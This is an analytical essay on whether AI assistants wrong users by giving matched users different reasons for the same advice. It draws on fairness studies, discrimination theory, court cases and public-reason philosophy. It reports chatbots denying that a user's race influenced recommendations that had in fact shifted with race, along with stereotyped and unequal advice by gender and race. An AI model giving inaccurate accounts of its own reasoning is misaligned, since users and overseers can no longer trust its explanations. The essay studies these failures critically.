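# When an AI assistant gives different people different reasons for the same answer

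## The question, and two users who get the same advice

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually give reasons along with their answers. They also adapt to the person asking, which their makers call personalisation, and this can change the reasons as well as the answer. Two people may then get the same good answer with different reasons because of who they seem to be. Researchers who study fairness in these systems have mostly compared answers, such as who gets a refusal or a lower salary figure. They have paid less attention to the reasons, and it is an open question whether giving people different reasons is harmful, wrong, a warning sign or simply good communication.

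Take an invented case. Greg and Lakisha have identical records: each has led two projects, with strong results. Each asks an assistant, "Should I apply for the team-lead post?" The assistant tells both of them yes. It tells Greg that he has led two projects and has strong results. It tells Lakisha that firms want more varied leadership and that she seems supportive. (The names echo a 2004 field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* American readers tend to take Greg for a white man and Lakisha for a Black woman.)

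Neither reply looks odd on its own, and Lakisha may be pleased with hers. The oddity shows only when the two are compared, which neither user can do, and real users can't either. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent leading models 86,000 queries about job negotiations, holding qualifications constant and varying the cues to the candidate's gender. In the open-ended replies, 80% of the mentions of childcare support went to women and 61% of the mentions of stock options or equity went to men, although none of the prompts included anything about a family. They describe the advice as "individually plausible yet systematically different". This is the closest measured case to the invented one, with the large difference that the models also recommended lower salaries to the women, so the answers were not equal.

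### Where a stated reason can appear

A stated reason is any justification that the assistant puts into words. It can appear in the reply or in an explanation the user asks for afterwards. It can also appear in a reasoning trace, the text that many models write while working towards an answer, which the user may or may not see.

A model's reasoning trace and its reply don't always match. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro purely technical programming problems, each with a line describing the developer it was helping. The developer's nationality came up in 30.2% of the reasoning traces but only 8.6% of the replies, while culturally specific greetings appeared in 19.2% of the traces and 65.4% of the replies. The researchers had tried five prompt formats and chosen the one that produced the most such mentions,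 so the percentages are high by design. Mentioning nationality is also not the same as giving it as a reason for the answer. Still, someone reading only the replies would have missed most of the cases in which nationality came up.

The explanations assistants give when asked can also be unreliable. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) had chatbots recommend universities and neighbourhoods and then asked them, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The chatbots often answered no even when their recommendations had shifted towards the user's race. So Lakisha's assistant might state three conflicting reasons, telling her that she seems supportive, focusing on her name in its trace, and citing her two projects when she asks.

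### How an assistant learns or guesses who is asking

An identity signal is anything that tells the assistant who a person is or may be. Lakisha could say that she is a Black woman. She could also sign her message, or she may have given her name months ago while fixing a cover letter and forgotten about it. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all support memory across sessions. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a memory can form when the user asks the model to remember something or when the model stores a detail unprompted. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported that the most common single memory in ChatGPT was the user's name, and that the system had access to a name in about 15% of chats at the time.

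An assistant can also guess a user's background from how they phrase a question, then tailor its answer to that background. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) call this implicit personalisation in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, and give the example "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American, for whom a football is brown, while for someone who writes "colour" it is probably black and white. Longer stretches of writing reveal more. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real earlier conversations before new questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and pay. The answers of both models they tested varied with the ethnicity and gender of the person who had written the earlier conversation.

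These signals are not interchangeable. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared a stored name, a rewriting into African American Vernacular English, an earlier conversation and an explicit line such as "User is a Black male", across 14.8 million prompts. They measured how far each signal moved a model's answers from those it gave with no signal. The manner of signalling mattered more than the group, since the movements were almost identical for Black and white users signalled in the same way (a correlation of about 0.98) but less similar for users of the same race signalled in different ways (about 0.66). The prompts allowed only a yes, a no or a number, so the study doesn't show whether reasons behave the same way.

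Developers sometimes deliberately have an assistant tailor its reasons, which means fitting them to the person who receives them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a research paper on how assistants should use stored memories, includes a prompt that allows the assistant to personalise framing and examples "even if the core answer is the same for everyone". An assistant following that prompt could produce replies like those Greg and Lakisha received while working as its designers intended.

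### Matched pairs

Researchers look for such differences by comparing a matched pair of requests, such as Greg's and Lakisha's, that are identical except for the identity signal. A single pair is very weak evidence, though, because models sample their replies, so the same request can get different replies on different runs.

Eloundou and colleagues tested a real request, "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" could mean electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. When the stored name was Anthony, ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time. With Ashley, the replies split roughly evenly between the two meanings. It took repeated runs to establish that the name had this effect.

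Suppose an assistant gave every user the track-record reason half the time and the varied-leadership reason the other half. Even though names had no effect, one pair in four (½ × ½) would look like Greg and Lakisha, and another one in four would look like the reverse, with Greg hearing about varied leadership. Eloundou and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones, which here gives 25% minus 25%, or zero. Another safeguard is the placebo pair, two requests that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as two names from the same group. If Greg and Brad get reasons as different as Greg and Lakisha do, the difference between Greg's and Lakisha's reasons is ordinary variation.

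Another problem with the invented pair is that Greg and Lakisha differ in both race and gender, so even a thousand runs could not show which one caused a difference in the answers. Separating the two effects would require adding an Emily and a Jamal. Names also suggest age and class.

### Four ways in which reasons can differ

The mildest difference is in wording, when the assistant gives the same reason but phrases it differently, as in "You have led two projects, so apply" and "You might consider applying, as you have led two projects." In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put 30 career-advice requests to two models under eight stated identities. Neither model refused any request, but GPT-4 hedged more with some users than with others, using about 0.75 hedging expressions per hundred words with younger men and 0.40 with older US-born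 women. They present the result as exploratory because they compared 28 pairs of identities per model without correcting for the number of tests.

In a difference of selection, the assistant picks different true reasons for different people. Perhaps firms do want more varied leadership, in which case what it told Lakisha was true and useful. But it didn't tell her what it told Greg about his record, all of which is equally true of hers.

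A difference of standard is deeper than one of selection, because the assistant applies a different test or generalisation to each person. It judges Greg against the job, by whether he has done this kind of work and done it well, but judges Lakisha by her temperament and what she would add to the firm's mix. One rough way to tell selection from standard is to swap the replies. Greg's reason would apply equally to Lakisha. The remark about seeming supportive would not fit Greg, and it had no basis in Lakisha's case either, because nothing in her record mentions it. It most likely came from a generalisation about women, or about women with names like hers. Born and colleagues object to this same step in the negotiation advice. They accept that women may on average care more about flexible hours, but argue that applying the average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own preferences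 is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate.

The replies may also differ in cause, meaning what produced each answer. The same record may have produced both yeses, with the identity signal affecting only the justification. Or the record may have produced Greg's yes while Lakisha's name produced hers, in which case the answers match by luck, and a slightly weaker record would have led to different answers. Greg's and Lakisha's replies therefore differ in wording, clearly differ in selection, and very much seem to differ in standard, but we can't tell from them whether the causes differed.

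### What "acceptable" can mean

The case assumes that the answer is acceptable, which can mean several things. It can mean that the answer is correct. Gupta and colleagues could check this because a program either passes its hidden tests or fails them, but a question like "Should I apply?" has no answer key. It can mean that the answer is harmless, so that following it leaves the person no worse off than other sensible advice would. Or it can mean that the answer is as good as what other people get. Kearney and colleagues used a comparative test of this sort. They checked whether answers stayed the same across users, not whether they were right, so an assistant that gave everyone the same wrong answer could pass.

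In practice, replies can be alike in one sense and different in another. Eloundou and colleagues rated replies for accuracy, clarity and other marks of quality and found no significant differences between groups of names. Those ratings did not reflect the different sorts of project Anthony and Ashley were getting, since engineering projects and nursery projects can be equally well written.

Suppose that Greg and Lakisha are both ready, have little to lose by applying, and get equally good yeses, so the yes is acceptable in every sense. The comparative sense is still ambiguous, because the comparison could cover only the word "yes" or the whole reply. Greg can use his reason in the interview, but Lakisha can hardly tell the panel that she seems supportive. Anyone who counts the reasons as part of the answer will deny that the two got the same answer.

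### The user and the person judged

Greg and Lakisha are asking about themselves. In much of the research, a third party, such as a recruiter screening CVs or a bank scoring loans, asks about someone else. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards the person in the chat first-person fairness, and distinguish it from third-person fairness. Veldanda (2026) studied the third-person kind in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*. He fixed a decision in advance, such as a job rejection, varied the demographic details of the person it concerned, and asked five models only to explain it. The explanations differed in length, tone and hedging.

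If a manager asks whether to promote Greg and then whether to promote Lakisha, the same person reads both explanations, so nobody can defend a difference between them as tailoring to the reader. Someone could make that defence if Greg and Lakisha each asked for themselves. Results from third-person questions therefore show what models can do, but they can't be applied in full to advice that users seek about their own lives.

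### Harm and wrong

People are harmed if they end up worse off, and wronged if they are treated as they should not be. Lakisha is harmed if she goes into the interview with nothing to say about her projects, or decides that her record must be weak because the assistant passed over it. If she instead applies, gets the post and never thinks about the reply again, she has not been harmed, but one can still think that the assistant wronged her by treating her as a sample of a group when she had asked about herself. A user can also be harmed without being wronged. If an assistant gives everyone the same jargon-heavy explanation, a user who can't follow it may end up worse off although nobody singled her out.

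Jin and colleagues ask people who design such systems whether a tailored response does more good than an untailored one, and for whom. They also ask whether using the person's background breaks a law, and whether users know about the tailoring and have consented to it. These legal and consent questions are separate from the question of harm and benefit, because a reply could break a law or lack consent and still leave every user better off.

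US discrimination law draws a roughly parallel distinction between disparate treatment, which is treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than another. Lakisha's complaint, if she has one, sounds like disparate treatment, since no neutral rule is apparent and her request differs from Greg's only in the identity signal.

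### Four views of the case

Some people think only the answer matters, and Greg and Lakisha both got a good one. Others think reasons should fit the listener, as a good teacher's do, so the strongest objection to Lakisha's reply is that it fits her badly. Some take the stricter view that giving unequal reasons is wrong in itself, whatever happens afterwards, because Lakisha had the same claim as Greg to a reply about her record. Others treat the difference mainly as evidence, as a court treats a pretext (a stated reason that hides the true one). If the reasons change with the user's identity, identity may have affected the answer too, and the next pair of answers may not match.

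## The view that only the answer matters

On the simplest of the four views, nothing has gone wrong, because the right advice for both Greg and Lakisha was yes, and both got it. Someone who holds this view can agree that Lakisha's reply is clumsy. But they deny that she has a complaint, because they think she has one only if she is worse off in some way, and they can't find any way in which she is.

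### Worse off than otherwise

The argument rests on a comparative account of harm, in which an event harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Berndt (2018), in *Harm and Discrimination*, analyses wrongful discrimination through comparisons of this kind. On this account, Lakisha can't show harm just by comparing her reply with Greg's. She has to show that she would have done better if the assistant had ignored her name. It would presumably then have told her yes, citing her two projects, and she would have applied, as she is going to do anyway.

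The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen developed a full theory of discrimination along these lines in his 2014 book *Born Free and Equal?* He begins with a definition, quoted in Andreas Bengtson's *Is Discrimination Harmful?* (forthcoming), that doesn't call discrimination wrong. Applied to our pair, it means that an agent discriminates against Lakisha in relation to Greg if the agent treats her worse than him because she has, or the agent believes she has, some property that he lacks. The property must be membership of a socially salient group, as Hellman (2014) explains in a review of the book. An employer who turns Jane down for being a woman therefore discriminates in this sense, unlike one who turns her down for her freckles.

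Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong "because it makes people worse off" than they would have been in some suitable alternative without it. According to Hellman, he counts stigma and lost opportunities as harms, as well as lost money, and gives more weight to the interests of people who are already badly off and to benefits for the deserving. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) describes welfare, priority for the worse off and desert as three features, none of which reduces to another. Bengtson rejects the theory but credits it with explaining why affirmative action differs morally from ordinary discrimination, which usually harms people who are already worse off.

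A defender of the assistant can therefore concede that it may have treated Lakisha worse than Greg because of her name, and so discriminated in Lippert-Rasmussen's neutral sense. On this view, the assistant still did nothing wrong if she ends up no worse off.

Whether someone is harmed depends largely on what counts as a suitable alternative for comparison. *Harmless Discrimination* (Slavny and Parr, 2015) discusses an example from Lippert-Rasmussen in which the head of a German university in the 1930s discriminates against a Jewish employee over promotion. The man has to emigrate to the United States and ends up much better off there. On the simple comparison he was not harmed, which is hard to accept. Lippert-Rasmussen considers comparing the man's life instead with one in which neither the university head nor anyone else discriminated from then on. The same change could matter for Lakisha.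 Suppose that without this reply she would have asked a second assistant, which would also have told her that she seems supportive. The reply she got did not leave her worse off on the simple comparison, but it may have left her worse off than if neither assistant had treated her that way.

A defender of this view can also count small harms that add up across many replies. If an assistant tells thousands of women that they seem supportive, it might change how women present themselves at interviews, even though nobody could trace a lost job to any one reply.

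Bengtson doubts that these repairs are enough. He imagines a racist gunman who kills a Black person for being Black, moments before a truck would have killed the victim anyway. The truck accident isn't discrimination, so it would still happen in an imagined world without discrimination. Compared with that world, the victim lost almost nothing, yet the racism still made the killing worse. Slavny and Parr go further, arguing that disrespect can make discrimination wrong even when it harms nobody.

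### Reasons that vary from run to run

People who hold this view can also point out that the assistant's reasons vary from run to run. If Lakisha asked again after lunch, she might hear about her two projects instead. It would be odd to say that the morning's reply wronged her if anyone might have received it.

Checking reasons also takes more work than checking answers. A program can count yeses or compare salary figures, but someone has to decide how to classify reasons and then classify them over many runs. That effort could go toward fixing wrong answers, such as the lower salary recommendations for women that Born and colleagues found, which can cost a woman money whatever reasons come with them.

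The point about variation applies less widely than it seems to, because reasons can vary from one reply to the next and still favor one person. Suppose the assistant mentions Greg's record in nine replies out of ten and Lakisha's in three out of ten. Both get varied reasons, but she is still far more likely to get the poorer ones. The argument from cost is better, but it only concerns priorities. A developer with a small budget may be right to fix the salary figures first, but that wouldn't make the reasons acceptable. Checking the answers and checking the reasons also overlap, since the replies an auditor collects to compare answers will often contain the reasons too.

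### What the courts ask for

US federal courts won't award damages to someone without an injury, even if the defendant broke a rule. The leading example is the Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies, sold businesses an alert that compared customers' names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The alert used only first and last names, so it produced many false matches. Because of one, a Nissan dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car, and his wife had to buy it in her own name.

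Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months the case covered. The plaintiffs had not proved that any business received the alerts about the other 6,332. A jury awarded the whole class more than $60 million. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could sue over the inaccurate files. The majority wrote, "No concrete harm, no standing". Standing is the right to bring a claim in federal court. The majority compared the other files to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer.

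The class also complained that TransUnion's letters told them of the alert separately from their credit files and left out a summary of their rights. This complaint is closer to Lakisha's, because it concerned how the company told people something. The Supreme Court let only Ramirez pursue it, because it saw no evidence that anyone else had relied on the letters or even opened them. By the same logic, a remark about Lakisha's name in a reasoning trace that nobody reads is like the unsent letter in the drawer, and a poor reason in the reply counts only if it affected her.

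The ruling gives the view limited support, though. The majority decided only who can claim damages in federal court, and assumed that TransUnion had broken the law. It also accepted that people who face an imminent and substantial risk of harm can ask a court to prevent it. Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that courts had for centuries let people sue over the violation of a personal right without proof of damage. He also thought common sense was enough to show that a letter calling someone a potential terrorist is harmful.

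The U.S. Supreme Court's *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) shows that a small injury can be enough to support a discrimination claim. Jatonya Muldrow was a police sergeant in a specialised intelligence unit. A new commander, who sometimes called her "Mrs." instead of "Sergeant", wanted a man in her place, and the department moved her to a uniformed job. She kept her rank and pay but lost her FBI status, take-home car and regular weekday hours, and went from priority investigations to supervising patrol officers. The lower courts rejected her claim because they did not consider the disadvantage significant. All nine justices voted to set aside that judgment. The majority held that she had to show "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of her employment, but not significant harm, and sent the case back.

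The statute in that case covers employers, and Lakisha's assistant isn't her employer, but the comparison is still useful. Muldrow kept the same rank and pay, much as Lakisha got the same yes as Greg, but she lost other things that had come with them. Looking only at the word "yes" repeats the lower courts' mistake. People who judge by outcomes can accept the ruling if they count these other losses as part of the outcome, since the majority still required a harm.

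The other justices disagreed about how much that requirement adds. Justice Kavanaugh thought that transferring someone because of race or sex was itself a harm, though he expected his approach and the majority's to give the same result in at least 99 cases out of 100. Justice Alito saw little difference between "some" harm and "significant" harm. He asked what we would think of a friend who claimed to have been harmed because the supermarket was out of a favourite peanut butter. A clumsy phrase from an assistant may well be that trivial, but a reason that changes how someone prepares for an interview may not be.

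### What Greg and Lakisha do next

Suppose Greg and Lakisha each have one evening to prepare. Greg has heard that his two projects and their results are his case for the job, so he writes down what each project was for, what went wrong and which figures he can quote. Lakisha has heard that firms want more varied leadership and that she seems supportive. She can do little with the remark about firms, so she spends the evening preparing stories about helping colleagues.

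Suppose the panel gives up to six marks for evidence of running projects and up to four for working with people. A candidate gets full marks on a topic they have prepared and half marks on one they haven't. Greg scores 6 + 2 = 8, and Lakisha scores 3 + 4 = 7. If the pass mark is eight, Lakisha followed sound advice and failed, but she would have passed with Greg's reason. This is harm in the comparative sense, because she did worse than she otherwise would have. The harm depends on how the panel weights the topics. If the weights were reversed, Lakisha would score eight and Greg seven, and her reason would have been the more useful one.

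Reasons also help people check and reuse advice. If Greg knows that a colleague did most of the work on one of his projects, he can see that the yes is less reliable than it sounds. If a similar job comes up next year, he can judge whether the same reason still holds. Lakisha can't easily check what firms want, and if that changes, she won't know from the reply whether she was ever qualified.

The answers themselves may also be less equal than they look, and a person can lose a good deal by getting the worse of two acceptable answers. Suppose the assistant tells Lakisha to apply for a job, and tells Greg to ask his director for a recommendation and then apply. Both answers are sound, so an auditor who checks each one separately will pass both. But if a recommendation would have won Lakisha the job, she is worse off than she would have been with Greg's answer.

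### Counting reasons among the outcomes

A defender of the view can reply that interview marks, missed recommendations and lost confidence are outcomes too, and should be counted. Lippert-Rasmussen's theory already allows for stigma and lost opportunities, so it can cover the interview example.

This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot. The original claim was that two matching yeses settle the matter. Now they settle it only if the reasons make no difference to what happens afterwards, and establishing that requires finding out what users did, not just reading the replies. Developers also can no longer excuse treating reasons as unimportant, since a bad reason can lead to someone losing a job just as a bad answer can. The defender can still claim that there is nothing to object to when a difference in reasons affects nobody.

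To stay distinctive, the outcome view can count as harms only effects that a stereotyped reason might not have had, such as a lower mark, an abandoned application or a hurt feeling. Slavny and Parr warn that a theory which counts every affront to dignity as a harm no longer differs much from its rivals. A defender therefore can't say that a stereotyped reason harms Lakisha in itself, even if she never notices and nothing follows from it.

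Two kinds of finding should therefore trouble someone who holds this view. The first is that the answer changes with the person's identity in close cases. Greg and Lakisha both have strong records, which may be the only reason they get the same answer. Suppose an auditor weakened both records step by step, and Lakisha's answer changed to no while Greg's was still yes. The claim that identity made no difference to the answer (in law, the same-decision defence) would then fail for people with borderline records.

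Users may fare worse because of the reasons they hear, even when the answer is right. To test this, researchers could recruit women with similar records, answer yes to all of them, and assign the reason at random, so that some hear about their projects and others hear that they seem supportive. They could then compare how many apply, what they prepare, and how they score with interviewers who don't know which reason each woman heard. Born and colleagues measured the advice that models gave, but not its effect on users. If the two groups did equally well in a trial large enough to detect a modest difference, the outcome view would look strong for this kind of advice. If the women who heard that they seemed supportive did worse, people who hold that view would have to call the reply harmful by their own standard, even though the answer was right.

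## The view that reasons should fit the listener

The trial could also show that some of the women do better after hearing about their projects and others after hearing something else. In that case, giving everyone the same reason would be a mistake. People who think reasons should fit the listener expect results like that, because they think whether an explanation works depends on what the listener already knows and what she wants to find out.

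Suppose two pupils ask a teacher why a negative number times a negative number is positive. One helps in her parents' shop, so the teacher tells her that cancelling three debts of £5 leaves you £15 better off, which makes −3 × −5 equal 15. The other likes algebra, so the teacher shows him that −3 × (5 + −5) must be zero. Multiplying it out gives −15 + (−3 × −5), so −3 × −5 must be 15. If the teacher swapped the explanations, both pupils might still be puzzled.

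A doctor may likewise prescribe the same blood-pressure tablets to two patients, telling the one whose father died of a stroke that they lower the risk of stroke, and the one with early kidney disease that they help protect the kidneys. Both reasons are true. The patients would probably remember less if the doctor recited the whole leaflet to each of them, though that would treat them more equally.

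Sometimes the answer should change too, as with the colour of a football. An assistant could avoid guessing by describing both kinds of ball to everyone, but Jin and colleagues count it as a failure when a model doesn't adapt and should have. They don't think adapting is always right, though. Their tests of benefit, law and consent come from three traditions in moral philosophy (consequentialism, deontology and contractualism), and they chose three uses for which they expected different results.

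They approved of adapting to American or British English but objected to writing a worse essay for a student because of how she phrases the request. To check for this, they gave seven models, now old, 518 essay prompts in standard American English, African American English and the English of second-language learners, and had a program score the essays. They reported a disparity in only one model, but five of the other six also met the threshold they had set, with differences in both directions.

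The remaining use is the most instructive for this view. Simulated users first stated a true or false belief, such as that the earth is round or flat, and then asked about another topic, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4 answered about 89% of the questions correctly for users who had stated a truth and about 82% for those who had stated a falsehood. A wrong answer may please the listener, but it doesn't fit her in the way a teacher fits an explanation to a pupil, which is to help the pupil see something true.

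### What users want, and what they get

A reply written for nobody in particular is still biased, because it suits some people better than others. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, compare a standard model to an off-the-peg suit, which fits people of average build fairly well. Kantharuban and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested seven chatbots that recommended universities and neighbourhoods. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. Users of other races had to reveal more about themselves before the chatbots recommended places with more people like them.

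Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Americans in April and May 2025 for *Personalization Double Binds*, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant saw 20 of 60 questions and marked those for which they would want a personalised reply. For what to make for dinner, 66% wanted one, compared with 63% for how to describe one's strengths and weaknesses in a job interview and 21% for writing a simple piece of Python code. Someone asking about a promotion therefore probably wants an answer about herself.

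Far fewer wanted an answer based on their group. Black participants wanted their race taken into account for 16.7% of the questions and White participants for 11.1%. Women wanted their gender taken into account for 23.0% and men for 19.9%. Black participants were also more worried than White ones about generic replies (6.2 against 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10) and about stereotyped ones (6.4 against 3.6), and women were more worried than men about both. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because these users risk stereotypes if they turn personalisation on and get replies designed around somebody else if they turn it off.

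In a second study, 800 people pasted 13 set questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and sent back the replies. Most differences by race or gender were not statistically significant. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, as one would expect, but Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods. Where people had wanted more tailoring, they often didn't get it. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian food to four.

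Wang and colleagues also report that on most topics the chatbots personalised more than people wanted. That finding is weaker because they counted every recommendation outside the five most common as personalised, so ordinary variation between runs would raise the figure.

Their comparison with laboratory methods is more useful. When they added a line like the one Kantharuban and colleagues used, "Keep in mind that I am Black", ChatGPT's model recommended the film *Black Panther* to every Black user and to 6% of White users. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended it to one of 400 people. Stating the user's identity in an experiment can therefore greatly exaggerate how differently assistants treat real users, at least in their recommendations.

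Chatbots in ordinary use seem to fit their reasons to the user, even where their recommendations hardly differ between groups. Wang and colleagues kept most of the full replies private because the replies often contained personal details that the chatbots had used to justify a recommendation.

Kantharuban and colleagues examined the wording of the explanations and found them poorly tailored. Their simulated users all had the same transport needs, but when only the dialect of the request varied, the chatbots stressed subways and buses to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and access by car to Asian users. They described a neighbourhood as "chef-friendly" to Hispanic users and "foodie-friendly" to Asian users. When users stated their race, the chatbots told Asian users about science and technology programmes and Black users about agricultural ones.

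These examples come from lists of the words most strongly associated with each group, so we can't tell from them how often a user would be given such a reason. The recommended places also varied, which could explain some of the wording. Still, a reply that fitted the listener would have started from the transport needs the listener had described, which were identical across groups.

### One conclusion, different premises

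Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state owes all its citizens the same reasons for a law. Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, argues that it does not. Consensus accounts hold that a law is legitimate only if all reasonable citizens can accept at least one common reason for it, while convergence accounts require only that each reasonable citizen has some reason to accept it, even if their reasons differ. A utilitarian may accept a law because it increases welfare and a Christian because it agrees with the Bible, and neither has to accept the other's argument.

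The philosopher Jonathan Quong objects that this makes people insincere. If Alf thinks Betty's religion is false, he must think that her religious reason for supporting the law is no reason, so he takes advantage of her mistake by relying on it. Billingham replies that people can be justified in believing something false. Aristotle was justified in thinking that the sun went round the earth, given the evidence he had. Similarly, Deborah can reject the authority of the Torah and still see that Charles, who accepts it, has a reason not to eat pork.

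An assistant could likewise recommend the same restaurant to Charles because it serves no pork and to Deborah because it is cheap. But Billingham only lets a speaker appeal to what the listener would have reason to accept after correcting obvious errors of reasoning and adding information that is easy to get. Charles's reason probably meets that standard, but an argument that relied on a user's belief in a flat earth would not.

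In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, John Rawls (1997) describes reasoning from conjecture, in which the speaker starts from what he believes to be the listener's doctrine and tries to show that it supports the conclusion. A secular citizen might tell a religious one that, on her own view, God sets limits to our liberty and that tolerating other faiths respects those limits. Rawls requires the speaker to say openly that he doesn't share the listener's premises. The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman has defended the method against worries that it is insincere, that it is a kind of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret other people's doctrines.

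The last worry applies strongly to an assistant, which may know a user's doctrine only from a passing remark. If a user says she is Catholic and asks whether to forgive her brother's debt, the assistant can reasonably begin "If you go by Catholic teaching on forgiveness" and let her correct it. Guessing her religion from her surname and arguing from Catholic premises as if the assistant held them would be worse.

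Rawls thought a government should not justify its basic institutions to one group at a time. He wanted a basis that all citizens could share, and thought that separate justifications "here and there until all are covered" would not provide one. He limited this objection to fundamental political questions, and to people such as judges, officials and candidates for office. He expressly left out universities, churches and the media. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* similarly ties the demand for justification to coercion, and an assistant that advises Lakisha to apply for a job isn't coercing her. So neither Rawls's objection nor the case for convergence settles whether an assistant may tailor its reasons. The part of the debate about honesty applies best to assistants.

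### What sincerity would require of an assistant

In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) defines a speaker as sincere if she believes what she says and means to say it. He argues that judges must publish at least one reason they believe is sufficient to justify their decision, and must not offer any reason as a justification unless they believe it is sufficient.

Speakers don't have to give every reason they have. Schwartzman imagines a judge who thinks two arguments each settle a case. His colleagues accept only the one he likes less, so he bases the opinion on it and leaves out the other. He has been sincere, though not completely open, and Schwartzman thinks he has done his duty. The doctor who mentions only strokes to one patient and only kidneys to another is in the same position, provided each reason is enough on its own to justify taking the tablets.

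Schwartzman considers the objection that judges need not be sincere, because a good argument justifies a decision whether or not the judge believes it. He answers partly on practical grounds that people are more likely to give good reasons when they believe them, and that nobody can challenge the real reasons for a decision if the judge has published different ones. He derives the duty of sincerity from courts' power to force people to do things, which an assistant lacks. An adviser's duty needs another source, and an obvious one is that people act on the reasons they are given, as Lakisha does when she decides how to spend her evening.

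An assistant may not believe anything, so a workable version of the rule could test for consistency instead. An auditor could describe the job to the assistant in a fresh conversation, without giving a name, and ask whether seeming supportive is a good enough reason to apply. If the assistant usually says no, it gave Lakisha a reason that it doesn't generally accept.

It ought to say no, because someone who had never led anything could seem supportive and add variety to the firm's leadership, and still be foolish to apply. Lakisha's two reasons are therefore not enough to justify applying, even if both are true. Greg's reason comes much closer. By Schwartzman's standard, the reply to Lakisha is flawed because it gives her nothing that would justify the advice, not because it leaves out a reason Greg heard.

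True statements can also mislead by omission. Schwartzman retells a story about St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and rowed past. Lakisha's assistant never says her record is weak, but she could get that impression from what it leaves out.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

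Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both documents allow tailoring. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to choose what to emphasise and to put things kindly, but not to create a false impression through selective framing. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. It also tells Claude not to take part in illegal discrimination against users, even if the business deploying it asks it to.

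OpenAI addressed matched pairs more directly in the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which asked its models to be consistent by default when two questions differ only in demographic details about the user or the subject, unless the context makes those details relevant. The replies to Greg and Lakisha would break this rule unless a name by itself counts as relevant context.

### Where tailoring should stop

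People who want reasons to fit the listener can still reject the reply Lakisha received, on several grounds. One is that the assistant responded to a trait it had guessed rather than a need she had stated. Kirk and colleagues warn that when a model infers traits instead of asking about them, profiling becomes more likely and people end up in categories they never agreed to.

A ban on all guessing would go too far, since the assistant has to guess to answer the football question or to notice that someone is a beginner. Those guesses are easier to defend than one based on a name. A beginner's phrasing is evidence about what she knows, which is what the explanation has to fit, whereas a name is very poor evidence about temperament. A mistaken guess about a football is also easy to spot and does little harm, but Lakisha can't see that the assistant has guessed anything.

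A person can mention their identity without asking for advice based on it. If Lakisha says that she is a Black woman while describing her career, she hasn't asked for reasons about race or gender. But if she says she is worried about being the only Black woman on the leadership team, she has raised the subject, and what the firm wants from its leaders becomes relevant to her question. The same remark about varied leadership could then be the most helpful part of the reply.

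This view also rests on the difference between choosing which true reasons to give and changing the standard. The doctor applies the same test to both patients, whether the tablets will do more good than harm, and tells each the part of the answer that matters most to them. The assistant, however, drops the test it used for Greg when it answers Lakisha.

Convergence doesn't excuse this. It allows people to accept a conclusion by quite different standards, but each standard belongs to the listener. Charles keeps the dietary laws because he accepts the Torah, whereas Lakisha never said that leaders should be chosen for being supportive. The assistant supplied that standard for her, apparently because of her name, and many people would call that disrespectful as well as unhelpful.

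Another useful test is whether the assistant could openly show each user the reasons it gave the other. Schwartzman discusses a similar test from Immanuel Kant, under which a principle affecting other people's rights is wrong if acting on it depends on keeping it secret. Schwartzman's example is a judge who follows the rule that criminal defendants always lose, and who could not keep following it after announcing it. The teacher and the doctor could comfortably show both explanations to both people. But if Lakisha saw Greg's reply, she would ask why hers left out her two projects, and the assistant could not give a true answer that she would be likely to accept.

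The test is imperfect. Schwartzman points out that it is hard to say how much imagined opposition should count against a principle. A user who shares the stereotype might see nothing wrong with Lakisha's reply. A kind explanation written for a frightened patient might also embarrass everyone if a stranger read it. Telling users about the tailoring would avoid the need to imagine their reactions, but assistants have been bad at disclosing it.

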